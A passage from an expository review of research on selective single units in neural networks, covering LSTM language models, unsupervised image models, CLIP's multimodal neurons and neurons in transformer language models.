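Nobody appears to have settled the disagreement. Garagnani notes that Martin did not replicate the 2014 results, and objects to both studies on the grounds that a real test of superposition requires a network to combine items it learned separately and has never held together. Both studies trained their networks on lists, so the networks were trained to hold words together from the start. This is a fair objection to treating either result as a model of human thought, but it does not help determine which study is right about selective units.

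More recent research has looked for the code in the activations of the whole layer. Sequences add a further difficulty, because the activity of a unit for "k" does not by itself identify which word the "k" was in. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) studied networks of gated recurrent units (a simpler relative of LSTM units) that memorised random sequences. Some of the networks used separate groups of units for different positions. Others used an "onion representation", in which each item is a direction in the space of activations and its position determines how strongly it is stored. If the first item is much stronger than the rest, the network can read it even though the items' directions overlap, then remove it and read the next.

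Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, tested this idea on a network with 128 LSTM units in its encoder, the part that reads the input. The network had learned to repeat 30,000 English words one speech sound (phoneme) at a time, and could also repeat 97 per cent of invented words. The researchers measured how much each new phoneme changed the network's state, including its memory cells. The change was largest for the first phoneme and became smaller after that, as the onion account predicts. But the direction of the change for a given phoneme also turned gradually from one position to the next, so they proposed a spiral instead.

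They then edited the stored state to replace one phoneme with another, for example to turn "ant" into "ast", and checked whether the network produced the new sequence. Edits that both scaled and rotated the phoneme's direction worked better than edits that only scaled it, and better than edits based on the assumption that each position has its own separate part of the state.

This network must hold several phonemes at once and can repeat new combinations of them. Bowers and colleagues thought these two abilities required letter units, but the network seems to manage both with a pattern spread over many units. However, a spiral code does not rule out units that are selective for one phoneme, because a direction in activation space can lie close to the axis of a single unit.

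## What selective units have been found in recurrent language models?

The networks that recalled lists of three-letter words had to hold several items at once because the experimenters designed the task that way. A network predicting ordinary text also has to carry information across intervening words, for example to predict where a quotation ends or whether a verb should be singular or plural. Between 2015 and 2019, three groups found single units that appeared to carry such information.

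### Predicting the next character

A language model is a network trained to predict how a text continues. Some models read one character at a time and give a probability for each possible next character, and others do the same with words. Nobody has to label the text, because the next character or word is the correct answer. Karpathy's blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) illustrates the task with the word "hello". After the first "l" the network should predict another "l", and after the second it should predict "o". The input is the same both times, so the network has to use what its hidden units retain from earlier characters.

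The output classes of a recurrent language model are characters or words. "Inside a quotation" is not one of these classes, so a unit that is active inside quotation marks is feature-selective rather than class-selective.

The units discussed here are LSTM units. Each has a memory cell, which stores one number from step to step, and three gates with values between 0 and 1:

memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × candidate value)

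output = output gate × tanh(memory)

The gates and the candidate value depend on the current input and the layer's previous outputs. The tanh function maps the stored number to a value between −1 and 1. While the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the stored number stays the same from one character to the next. The studies below all examined the memory cells, which Martin had not measured.

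### Quotation marks, line lengths and if-statements

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained character-level networks on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). They then coloured each character in passages of text according to the value of one memory cell and looked for patterns.

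One unit tracked the position within a line. Its value started high and fell slightly with each character until the next line break. A forget gate just below 1 would produce this behaviour. At .97, for example, a stored value of 1 falls to about .12 after 70 characters, roughly the length of a line in their copy of the novel. Another unit switched on inside quotation marks. In the code, other units were active in the parentheses after an "if", or inside comments and strings, and one became more active as the indentation increased.

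The quotation unit stayed active through a passage of about 230 characters, although training had traced errors back over only 100 characters at a time. The network could not have learned directly from a quotation that long. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the unit developed on shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones.

They do not discuss why the if-statement unit appeared in the Linux network and not in the one trained on Tolstoy. The obvious explanation is that a novel contains no program code, so tracking if-statements would not have improved the network's predictions. But testing the network on the novel could not have revealed such a unit even if one existed. Running the Linux code through the Tolstoy network would have been a better check, since a unit that had learned to track parentheses in prose might also have responded to the code.

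Karpathy's blog post gives the only estimate of how many units are interpretable, about 5 per cent. He describes the hidden state as largely distributed. He doesn't explain how he counted the interpretable units or what qualified a unit, so the figure is best read as one researcher's impression. The post also shows units from a network trained on Wikipedia's markup. One was active inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but only after the second opening bracket. Something else in the network must have detected the first bracket, and he suggests that a different unit did.

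None of these units has a selectivity score, so it is unclear how often the quotation unit missed a quotation or switched on outside one. There is better evidence that the network as a whole tracked these features. Karpathy and colleagues compared it with a statistical model that used only the previous 20 characters. The network was only slightly better at predicting a closing brace when the opening brace was within 20 characters, but much better when it was somewhat further back. Nobody removed the units in the pictures, so the comparison does not show that the network relied on them.

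### The sentiment unit

Two years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported a unit whose accuracy they could measure. They trained a network with a single layer of 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, or 38 billion bytes of text. The network read one byte (usually one character) at a time and predicted the next. Training took about a month.

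The researchers tested whether the network had learned anything useful for telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. They ran each review through it, recorded the final values of all 4,096 memory cells, and trained a classifier on those values. The classifier computed a weighted sum, with a penalty that pushed the weights of unhelpful units towards zero. On sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, it reached 91.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.2 per cent for the best earlier system. It needed only a few hundred labelled examples to beat all previous results.

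That efficiency suggested that only a few of the 4,096 numbers mattered. The researchers inspected the weights and found one unit that corresponded directly to sentiment. On full-length film reviews from the IMDB website, the distribution of its values had two clearly separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used the whole layer.

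If half the reviews are positive, 92.3 per cent accuracy corresponds to an informedness of about .85. AlexNet's best monarch unit scores slightly higher, but false alarms matter much less when there are two equally common classes. If the sentiment unit makes both kinds of error equally often, about 92 per cent of the reviews above its threshold are positive. Its activations for the two classes still overlap, so its B-sel is zero.

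The researchers also had the network write new reviews while they held the unit at 1 or at −1. The five samples they print for the positive setting are mostly enthusiastic, including one that begins "Best hammock ever!" The five for the negative setting are complaints about broken or ill-fitting products, though one opens with "Great little item". Radford and colleagues suggest that such lapses may reflect the training data, which contained over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Ten samples are too few to measure the effect, but they show that the unit influences what the network writes.

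Radford and colleagues say it is an open question why sentiment ended up in one unit. Sentiment helps predict the words of a review, which explains why the network would represent it somewhere. They also point out that an LSTM's gates act on each memory cell separately, which may make the network more likely to store a feature in a single cell.

### What happens without it

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether a classifier needs the sentiment unit. They trained new classifiers on units from the network Radford and colleagues had released, using all the units, the sentiment unit alone, or all the others. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy on four sets of reviews.

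| Units available to the classifier | Stanford film sentences | Rotten Tomatoes sentences | Product reviews | IMDB full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and accuracy on the Stanford sentences rose slightly. Some other units came close to matching the sentiment unit when used alone. Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 units chosen at random, and most of them outperformed the sentiment unit. A random set of 100 would include the sentiment unit only about 2.4 per cent of the time, so its presence cannot explain the result.

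These findings are compatible with the earlier ones. Radford and colleagues measured how much the other units add to the sentiment unit, whereas Donnelly and Roegiest measured how much the sentiment unit adds to the others. If the sentiment unit and the other units carry the same information, neither adds much to the other, as in the IMDB column, where the sentiment unit alone does almost as well as the other 4,095 units combined.

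Radford and colleagues concluded that one number represents almost all the information about sentiment that the network retains. This is a reasonable description of long reviews if it means that the unit contains nearly all of that information, but it is wrong if it means that the other units contain very little. The comparison with 100 random units does not show whether any one of them resembles the sentiment unit, because a weighted sum of 100 weak indicators can be accurate when their errors partly cancel out. It does show that the network has a distributed representation of sentiment alongside the selective unit.

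Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit only from the classifier's inputs. The language model was intact while it processed the reviews, so the unit could influence all the other units at every step, and some of the sentiment information the classifier found in them may have come from it. The classifier also learned new weights after the removal, whereas a language model with the unit silenced would keep its old ones. The experiment therefore does not show whether the language model would still track sentiment, or predict text as well, without the unit.

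They also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence, which reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used the final state of all the units from 91.8 to 52.2 per cent. Adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.2 per cent. One extra word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent. When the classifier used each unit's average over the whole text instead, accuracy on the Stanford sentences stayed at about 89 per cent with either word. Radford and colleagues had described the sentiment unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, so its final value may depend heavily on how a review ends, but this test did not examine the unit separately.

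The unit seems to recur across training runs. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network and again found one unit that strongly predicted sentiment. Its sign was the opposite of the original's, with high values for negative reviews, as was that of the unit in an earlier reproduction by Nvidia. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that later language models represent sentiment mostly along a single direction in activation space, which need not align with any one unit.

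### Units for grammatical number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) looked for important units by first damaging the network and then examining activations. They used an existing word-level model with two layers of 650 LSTM units each, trained on Wikipedia. They tested whether the model gave the correct form of a verb a higher probability than the incorrect form. For example, in "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although the nearest noun, "cars", is plural.

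They silenced each of the 1,300 units in turn by fixing its activation at zero, and tested the network on 600 sentences of each type. Two units stood out, both in the second layer. Silencing unit 776 caused errors only when the subject was plural, and silencing unit 988 caused errors only when it was singular. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent.

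| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy openly and deliberately greets... | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet... | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boys near Pat greet... | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| The boy near the car greets... | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets... | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet... | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
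| The boys near the cars greet... | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets... | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet... | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Removing either unit made little difference in short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", or when only one or two adverbs came before the verb. It did the most damage when a noun that differed in number from the subject came between the subject and the verb. For "the boys near Pat", accuracy fell below 50 per cent, so the damaged network usually chose a verb that agreed with "Pat".

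The two units use their gates to preserve the subject's number. When a singular subject appears, unit 988's input gate opens and the unit stores a strongly negative value. The input gate then nearly closes, so later nouns cannot overwrite the value, while the forget gate stays close to 1. The output gate opens just before the verb. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. Each unit's outgoing weights to singular verb forms are clearly separated from those to plural forms, so its output favours one set over the other.

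The rest of the network also represents number, but for less time. Lakretz and colleagues trained a decoder to read the subject's number from all units except 776 and 988 when the subject appeared, then applied it at later words. It worked for several words, but at a second noun with the opposite number its score fell to zero, where chance is .5. The decoder was consistently wrong there because the units had switched to representing the number of the latest noun. Ten such short-range units had outgoing weights like those of units 776 and 988. Removing all ten damaged performance on the easy sentences more than removing random sets of ten did.

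A new decoder trained at the second noun might still have recovered the subject's number from the other units. If the number was there, the network could not use it well, because its choices were close to chance without the relevant number unit.

### The syntax unit

This mechanism only works if some signal controls when the number units store a value and when they release it. To look for such a signal, Lakretz and colleagues used the activations of all the units to predict how many grammatical phrases were still unfinished at each word. The predictions explained 85 per cent of the variance on new sentences, and a small group of units contributed unusually strongly to them.

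One of them, unit 1150, tracked the relation between subject and verb. Its activity rose from the subject onwards and dropped sharply after the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. It had exceptionally positive weights to the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally negative weights to their input gates. When active, it therefore tends to preserve the number units' stored values and block input from new nouns.

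The evidence that the network depends on unit 1150 is weaker than the evidence that it depends on the number units, 776 and 988. Removing the whole group of syntax units reduced accuracy on most of the difficult sentences, although one of the five results was only marginally significant. But Lakretz and colleagues had already removed every unit separately, and only removing unit 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences to about chance. If unit 1150 were the only source of the signal to both number units, removing it should have been just as harmful. Other units probably help control the number units' gates.

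### Grandmother cells for grammar?

Lakretz and colleagues, citing Bowers, call units 776 and 988 "grandmother" cells, and they apply the term to the sentiment unit too. They define grandmother cells loosely, as neurons or sets of neurons that code for specific information in a non-distributed way. This is broader than Bowers's theory of one cell for each familiar thing, since a plural unit responds to a grammatical property that thousands of nouns share, and the sentiment unit represents a scale from negative to positive.

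Removing either number unit caused errors specific to the number it carried, as expected of a dedicated unit, whereas removing the most selective letter units of Bowers and colleagues had done little damage. This may be partly because the units were found in different ways. Searching for selective activations can turn up units the network doesn't depend on, which removing units and checking for damage would rule out. But the removal method misses information that is duplicated across units, which is why it did not identify any individual short-range number units.

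The contrast with the sentiment unit has a similar explanation, though the two removal experiments differed too much to compare directly. Lakretz and colleagues silenced units inside the network without retraining it, whereas Donnelly and Roegiest retrained a separate classifier. A review usually expresses its sentiment many times, so many units can pick it up independently. But in "the boys near the car greet", only "boys" shows before the verb that the subject is plural, and "car" then overwrites most of the network's record of that.

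Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings held in versions of the model trained from other starting weights and with other settings, but they give no figures. A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), builds on the same number and syntax units. Lakretz and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Yova Kementchedjhieva and Adam Lopez, who found that a single unit in a character-level network tracked the boundaries between morphemes, the meaningful parts of words.

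## Do selective units appear when networks are trained without class labels?

The sentiment unit developed in a network trained only to predict the next character, without labels for which reviews were favourable. AlexNet was trained with class labels, and its output units use the hidden units' activations to distinguish the classes, so training favours hidden units whose activations differ between classes. If selective units appeared only under such an objective, they would be a by-product of the labels and would be little evidence of how networks represent things in general.

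Other networks learn from targets that come with the data, by reconstructing their input, generating new images or matching pictures to captions. These networks have no output classes, so after training the experimenter chooses what to test the units for. A unit that responds to faces in such a network is, strictly speaking, feature-selective rather than class-selective.

### Faces in YouTube frames

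In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether something like a grandmother cell could arise from unlabelled data. This would suggest that a baby could learn to group faces just by seeing many of them. They trained a nine-layer autoencoder with a billion connections on 10 million frames, each from a different YouTube video. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input from its hidden activations. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

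The network's training objective put some pressure on units to be selective. It combined the reconstruction error with a penalty that favours few active units per image. In Földiák's table, average sparsity and average selectivity were equal, so a penalty of this kind also pushes units to respond to fewer images, though it does not specify which ones.

Le and colleagues tested every unit on 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces and the rest random ImageNet photographs. For each unit they tried 20 equally spaced thresholds and kept the one with the highest accuracy. They ran similar tests for human bodies and cat faces, with the same proportion of positive images. The table gives the accuracy of the best unit in each test, along with three baselines. The linear filters were 100,000 patches cut from the training images, each compared directly with the test images.

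| Target | Always answering "no" | Best unit before training | Best linear filter | Best unit after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8% | 67.0% | 74.0% | 81.7% |
| Human bodies | 64.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| Cat faces | 64.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 74.6% |

The researchers chose the best unit and its threshold on the same images they used to score it, which inflates the measured accuracy. The inflation is probably small, because the same selection in the untrained network raised accuracy only about two percentage points above the 64.8 per cent achieved by always answering "no face".

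A more serious concern is that the faces and the other photographs came from different collections, so a unit could score well by responding to differences in framing or background. As a control, Le and colleagues removed every training image in which a standard face detector found a face. The best unit's accuracy then fell to 72.5 per cent, slightly below the best linear filter, so the unit's advantage over simple filters depended on seeing faces during training. The unit also kept responding when the researchers shifted, resized or rotated faces, though each of these tests used only ten faces.

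An accuracy of 81.7 per cent means about 6,770 errors, but it does not show how many were misses and how many were false alarms. If they were all misses, the unit detected 48 per cent of the faces and never responded to anything else, which gives an informedness of .48 at that threshold. If they were all false alarms, it detected every face but also responded to 28 per cent of the other images, which gives .72. The histograms of the unit's activations show some errors of both kinds, so the true value lies between these limits. AlexNet's best monarch unit had an informedness of .91, although its threshold was chosen to maximise informedness and the face unit's was not.

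Coates, Karpathy and Ng (2012), in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, used a more informative measure. They cut 57 million small grey patches at random from the thumbnails of 1.4 million YouTube videos. By their estimate, far fewer than one in a thousand contained a well-framed face. They built two layers of filters by clustering rather than by training an autoencoder, so that each second-layer filter corresponded to a group of similar patches.

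Each filter was scored by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is close to the average precision described earlier and is lowered by both misses and false alarms. Only a few of the 150,000 second-layer filters were good face detectors. The best scored 86 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the best filter learned directly from the pixels of whole patches and 77 per cent for a linear classifier trained on labelled faces. The comparison with the classifier is uneven, because the second-layer filter was built on two layers and was the best of 150,000. Still, a score of 86 per cent would be very hard to reach by chance, since faces made up only a small part of the test set.

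Both studies searched for the most face-selective unit, so they show that face-selective units can develop without labels, but not that a typical unit in these networks is selective for any object.

### Sofas, trees and doors in generated images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks with opposing objectives. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. (The term "adversarial training" also refers to training a classifier on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make it fail. That is a different procedure.)

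In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied the hidden units of generators, each trained to produce one kind of scene, such as living rooms or churches, without labels for the objects in the training photographs. A generator's input is random, so its units do not respond to objects the way a classifier's do. The researchers therefore checked whether a unit was active in the places where a particular object then appeared in the finished picture.

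To find the objects, the researchers used a separate network trained on labelled photographs to outline 336 types of object, along with some parts and materials. They then measured how much each unit's active region overlapped with each type of object. Network Dissection had used a fixed threshold for each unit, which limited the possible score. For GANs, the researchers chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and object type, using the one that made the unit most informative about that object.

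In a dining-room generator, one unit matched tables with an overlap score of .34, although the tables differed in colour, shape, material and viewpoint. If the unit's region and the tables cover equal areas, this score means that about half of each lies inside the other. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in one layer of a living-room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas. To count as a match, a unit needed only an overlap score above .05, barely stricter than Network Dissection's .04, and agreement on at least three quarters of the pixels. Even a unit that is never active meets the second condition for an object that covers little of the picture.

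The matches were concentrated in the middle of the network. In a generator of living-room images with 14 convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched an object, though two tended to match ceilings. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects or their parts, with the greatest variety of objects in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. Classifiers have their object units near the end, but a generator outputs pixels, so it makes sense that its last layers deal with local detail.

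In a stricter test of one layer, human raters described the image regions where each of the 512 units was most active. For 201 units (39 per cent), at least half of the descriptions agreed on a word. The automatic method found a label for 154 of these units, and 149 of those labels were accepted by most raters. Some disagreements arose because people saw only the 20 images that activated each unit most strongly. They labelled one unit "sofa", but across 1,000 images it was more often active on ceilings. The strongest activations can therefore mislead people about units in a generator, as they can about units in a classifier.

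Bau and colleagues also found that the number of matching units grew during training and increased when they changed the GAN in ways that made its pictures more realistic. Part of this growth could come from the measurement, because the outlining network makes more mistakes on unrealistic pictures. They saw such mistakes in an older GAN, where some units appeared to match sky and ground in bedrooms.

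### Removing trees and adding doors

A unit can match trees without helping to produce them. To test for causation, the researchers forced groups of units to zero, or to the average value they had wherever the object was present, and measured how much of the object appeared:

Average causal effect = (amount of the object with the units forced on) − (amount with the units forced off)

They found that objects usually depended on several units, so they searched for the group with the largest effect. They gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1, then optimised the weights to increase the effect while keeping the weights small. For most tests, they kept the 20 units with the highest weights.

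Switching off tree units removed trees from pictures of churches but left the buildings intact, and more trees disappeared as more units were switched off. In pictures of conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which object the units were selective for. Switching off the units for tables or chairs made those objects smaller or sparser but rarely removed them. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, though not from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator treats an object as optional only if some training scenes lack it. Another possibility is that the generator uses more than 20 units to produce common objects.

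These effects are unlikely to result from general damage to the generator. In a separate test, the researchers switched off 20 units that were active in visibly flawed pictures, and raters preferred the new pictures to the originals 72.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers switched off 20 random units instead, raters had no overall preference, choosing the new pictures 49.9 per cent of the time.

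Adding objects was less reliable. The researchers forced 20 door units on at one position in pictures of churches. A door appeared if the position was on a building, especially where there was already a window or brickwork. The door's size, style and orientation suited the building. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. If there was already a door, it sometimes became larger instead.

The researchers traced the change through the later layers and found that it had a larger effect on buildings than on trees or sky. They could not explain how the later layers suppressed it, but the result does show that a door in the finished picture depends on the door units together with other activations, which determine whether a door can appear and what it looks like.

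### One unit for each way an image can vary

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also reconstructs its input, but it passes the information through a small layer of noisy latent units. For each image, the encoder gives each latent unit a mean and a spread. The network draws a random value from that range, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the values drawn. Training maximises:

reconstruction quality − β × (distance from a standard bell curve)

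If a unit has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every image, the distance is zero and the unit carries no information. The second term therefore penalizes information. In an ordinary VAE, β is 1. A network with a different value, usually higher, is called a β-VAE.

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, call a representation disentangled if each unit is sensitive to one factor of variation and fairly insensitive to the others. They trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE on pictures of a blob that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latent units, while the β-VAE, with β set to 150, used two.

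They argue that when little information can pass, the network gains most by recording whatever affects the most pixels. They tested this with a simplified network that received the true factors directly, gradually letting it pass on more information. At 3.1 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), its pictures showed only the position of a shape. Size was present at 7.3 nats, the type of shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. Because these factors differ so much in value, they call for different levels of precision. The noise is separate for each latent unit, so the network can vary the precision only from one unit to another, which encourages it to give each factor its own unit.

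They then trained a full autoencoder with ten latent units on coloured shapes, slowly raising the same limit during training. When the researchers changed one unit at a time, five units each altered a different property: vertical position, horizontal position, size, shape or rotation. Three others altered colour, and two had no effect. The researchers judged this by looking at the resulting pictures and did not give a score.

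These units are selective in a different sense from a face unit or a bus unit. A position unit has a value for every image but doesn't divide the images into natural groups. If hearts and squares are equally likely to appear anywhere, its maximum informedness for hearts will be close to zero. The shape unit comes closest to class selectivity, but it represents several shapes with a single number, much like the unit whose activation fell into bands for different logical connectives.

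The result may also depend on the data. A program drew the shapes by varying a few factors independently, so the list of factors to find was short. On images of chairs, Burgess and colleagues found units that changed properties such as size, viewing angle or leg style, but could not say exactly which factors the units should represent.

*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) confirms that higher values of β tend to help, but reports that some networks with β set to 4 failed to record a cube's rotation and drew a cylinder instead. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) objects that the gradual increase in information is hard to control and might make disentangling worse on some datasets.

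### Spider-Man and Donald Trump in CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP on pairs of images and captions from the internet. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and training adjusts both so that an image matches its own caption better than other captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines the last convolutional layer of the image network. One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and pictures of the written word "spider". The paper calls such units multimodal and compares them with human neurons that responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of one actress.

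They sampled 50 units to estimate how many they could interpret. For each unit, they looked at generated images and at the photographs and pictures of words that activated it most. They judged 76 per cent of the units interpretable and 18 per cent polysemantic, and could not make sense of the remaining 6 per cent. Because the sample was so small, the true interpretable share could be anywhere from 64 to 88 per cent. The estimate also rests mainly on the inputs that activate each unit most, as the earlier precision scores did.

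"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" tests a "Donald Trump" unit more thoroughly than the others. The researchers collected about 650 images that activated the unit to different degrees and labelled them without seeing the activations. More than 90 per cent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. A second test used photographs of named people giving speeches. The unit was most active for Trump and less active for close colleagues such as Mike Pence.

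Goh and colleagues caution that the first test measures precision but not recall. Most images have activations near zero, so any pictures of Trump the unit missed would be hard to find among them. The test with speech photographs partly addresses this because it starts from the person, but the researchers did not calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. "Related to Trump" is also a broad category, covering his slogans and caricatures as well as his face.

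Goh and colleagues report that CLIP represents the vast majority of the people it recognises by combinations of units, rather than by one unit each, and that the Trump unit helps to represent Pence. Trump was the only person for whom they found a unit in every version of CLIP they examined. They reject the label "grandmother neuron" because the units also respond to associated things. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, CLIP can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, but the researchers could not find a unit or a simple combination of units that represented the city.

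CLIP's units carry useful information about ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even though CLIP was not trained to sort images into them. A simple classifier trained on these units used an average of only three per class. The correct class was among its top five guesses 56.4 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing.

CLIP is weaker evidence than the YouTube autoencoder that selectivity can arise without labels, because a caption that names Donald Trump works much like a label, even though nobody has drawn up a fixed list of people. Goh and colleagues expect matching images with text to produce abstract visual units. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found units that respond to image content in a language model originally trained only on text. Changing those units' activations could remove a concept from the model's captions.

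### Comparing networks trained with and without labels

It is hard to tell from these studies whether labels make units more selective, because each study used a different measure. Few researchers have reported hit and false-alarm rates for units in networks trained without labels. Gale and colleagues calculated them for AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all trained with labels. An accuracy of 81.7 per cent for faces, an overlap of .34 for tables and a precision above 90 per cent for Trump cannot be compared directly with each other or with the results for AlexNet.

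The original Network Dissection study of 2017 applied the same overlap test to AlexNet-style networks trained with labels and to others trained on self-supervised tasks, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph, where the target comes from the data itself. The self-supervised networks had many units that matched textures but relatively few that matched objects. The task also mattered, since the network trained to add colour received only grey images and had almost no colour units. On this evidence, selective units can form without labels, but labels increase the number selective for objects. The gap may be smaller with newer self-supervised methods, because those of 2017 produced much weaker image recognition than labels did.

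## Do transformers contain selective units?

Transformers, introduced in 2017, have replaced recurrent networks in language modelling and become the usual choice for encoding images. They contain the same basic kind of hidden units as MLPs, and some of these units respond mainly to French text, JavaScript code or a single letter.

### Neurons and the residual stream

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words, parts of words or patches of an image, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. This list, the residual stream, passes through a series of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between tokens, and a small MLP with one hidden layer processes each token separately. Researchers usually call the MLP's hidden units neurons. Each neuron does two things:

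activation = f(incoming weights × stream + bias)

contribution to the stream = activation × outgoing weights

The function f, often a smooth variant of ReLU, acts on each neuron separately, so its result depends on the choice of axes. For example, if two neurons receive 1 and −1, ReLU outputs 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. Because the axes matter, training can give single neurons a meaning that arbitrary mixtures of them lack.

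No activation function acts on the separate numbers in the residual stream. One could rotate the whole stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, and in principle get the same output. Any single number in the stream should therefore mean no more than a mixture of them, and the design gives no reason to expect selective units there. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that some coordinates do stand out in practice. It tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, which adjusts the size of updates separately for each dimension, and rules out layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes.

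### French text and "social security"

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven Pythia language models for neurons that signal any of more than 100 features, such as the language of a passage or a person's occupation. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (mostly weights). For each feature, the researchers trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons, or only one. They scored these by F1, which combines precision P and hit rate H:

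F1 = 2PH / (P + H)

One neuron was active almost only on French text. When the researchers fixed such a neuron at zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the model's prediction error rose by 8 per cent on French text and hardly changed on other text. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, fixing one at zero raised the error on French text by only 0.2 per cent. The larger model may spread the information over more neurons or compensate in later layers, and this experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

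The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one feature, because a random sample of text can miss a rare second one. Even a high F1 can be misleading. One neuron separated the titles of scientific papers from other tokens with an F1 above .95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the comparison tokens to lower the score much.

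In early layers, the researchers found features spread over several neurons. A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, so it has to detect that the pair has a meaning of its own. Many neurons seemed to separate such a pair perfectly from other pairs containing either word, but when the researchers looked at more text, they found that these neurons also responded to unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". However, the sum of three neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed. Each of the three responds to many phrases, but they have few phrases in common.

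This is feature superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons. It works well here and avoids the superposition catastrophe because only one two-token phrase can end at a given token, so the network does not have to represent several phrases at the same token.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that reappear across five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. Such neurons are unlikely to be accidents of one training run. For each neuron in one model, they used 100 million tokens to find the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most. From that correlation, they subtracted the highest correlation they found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if the average difference exceeded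 .5.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was similar in a small Pythia model (1.26 per cent) but higher in GPT-2 small (4.16 per cent). Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists, and the choice strongly affects how many neurons qualify. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on GPT-2 small. Late in training, 11.3 per cent of neurons passed a threshold of .4, 5.7 per cent passed .5 and 2.4 per cent passed .6.

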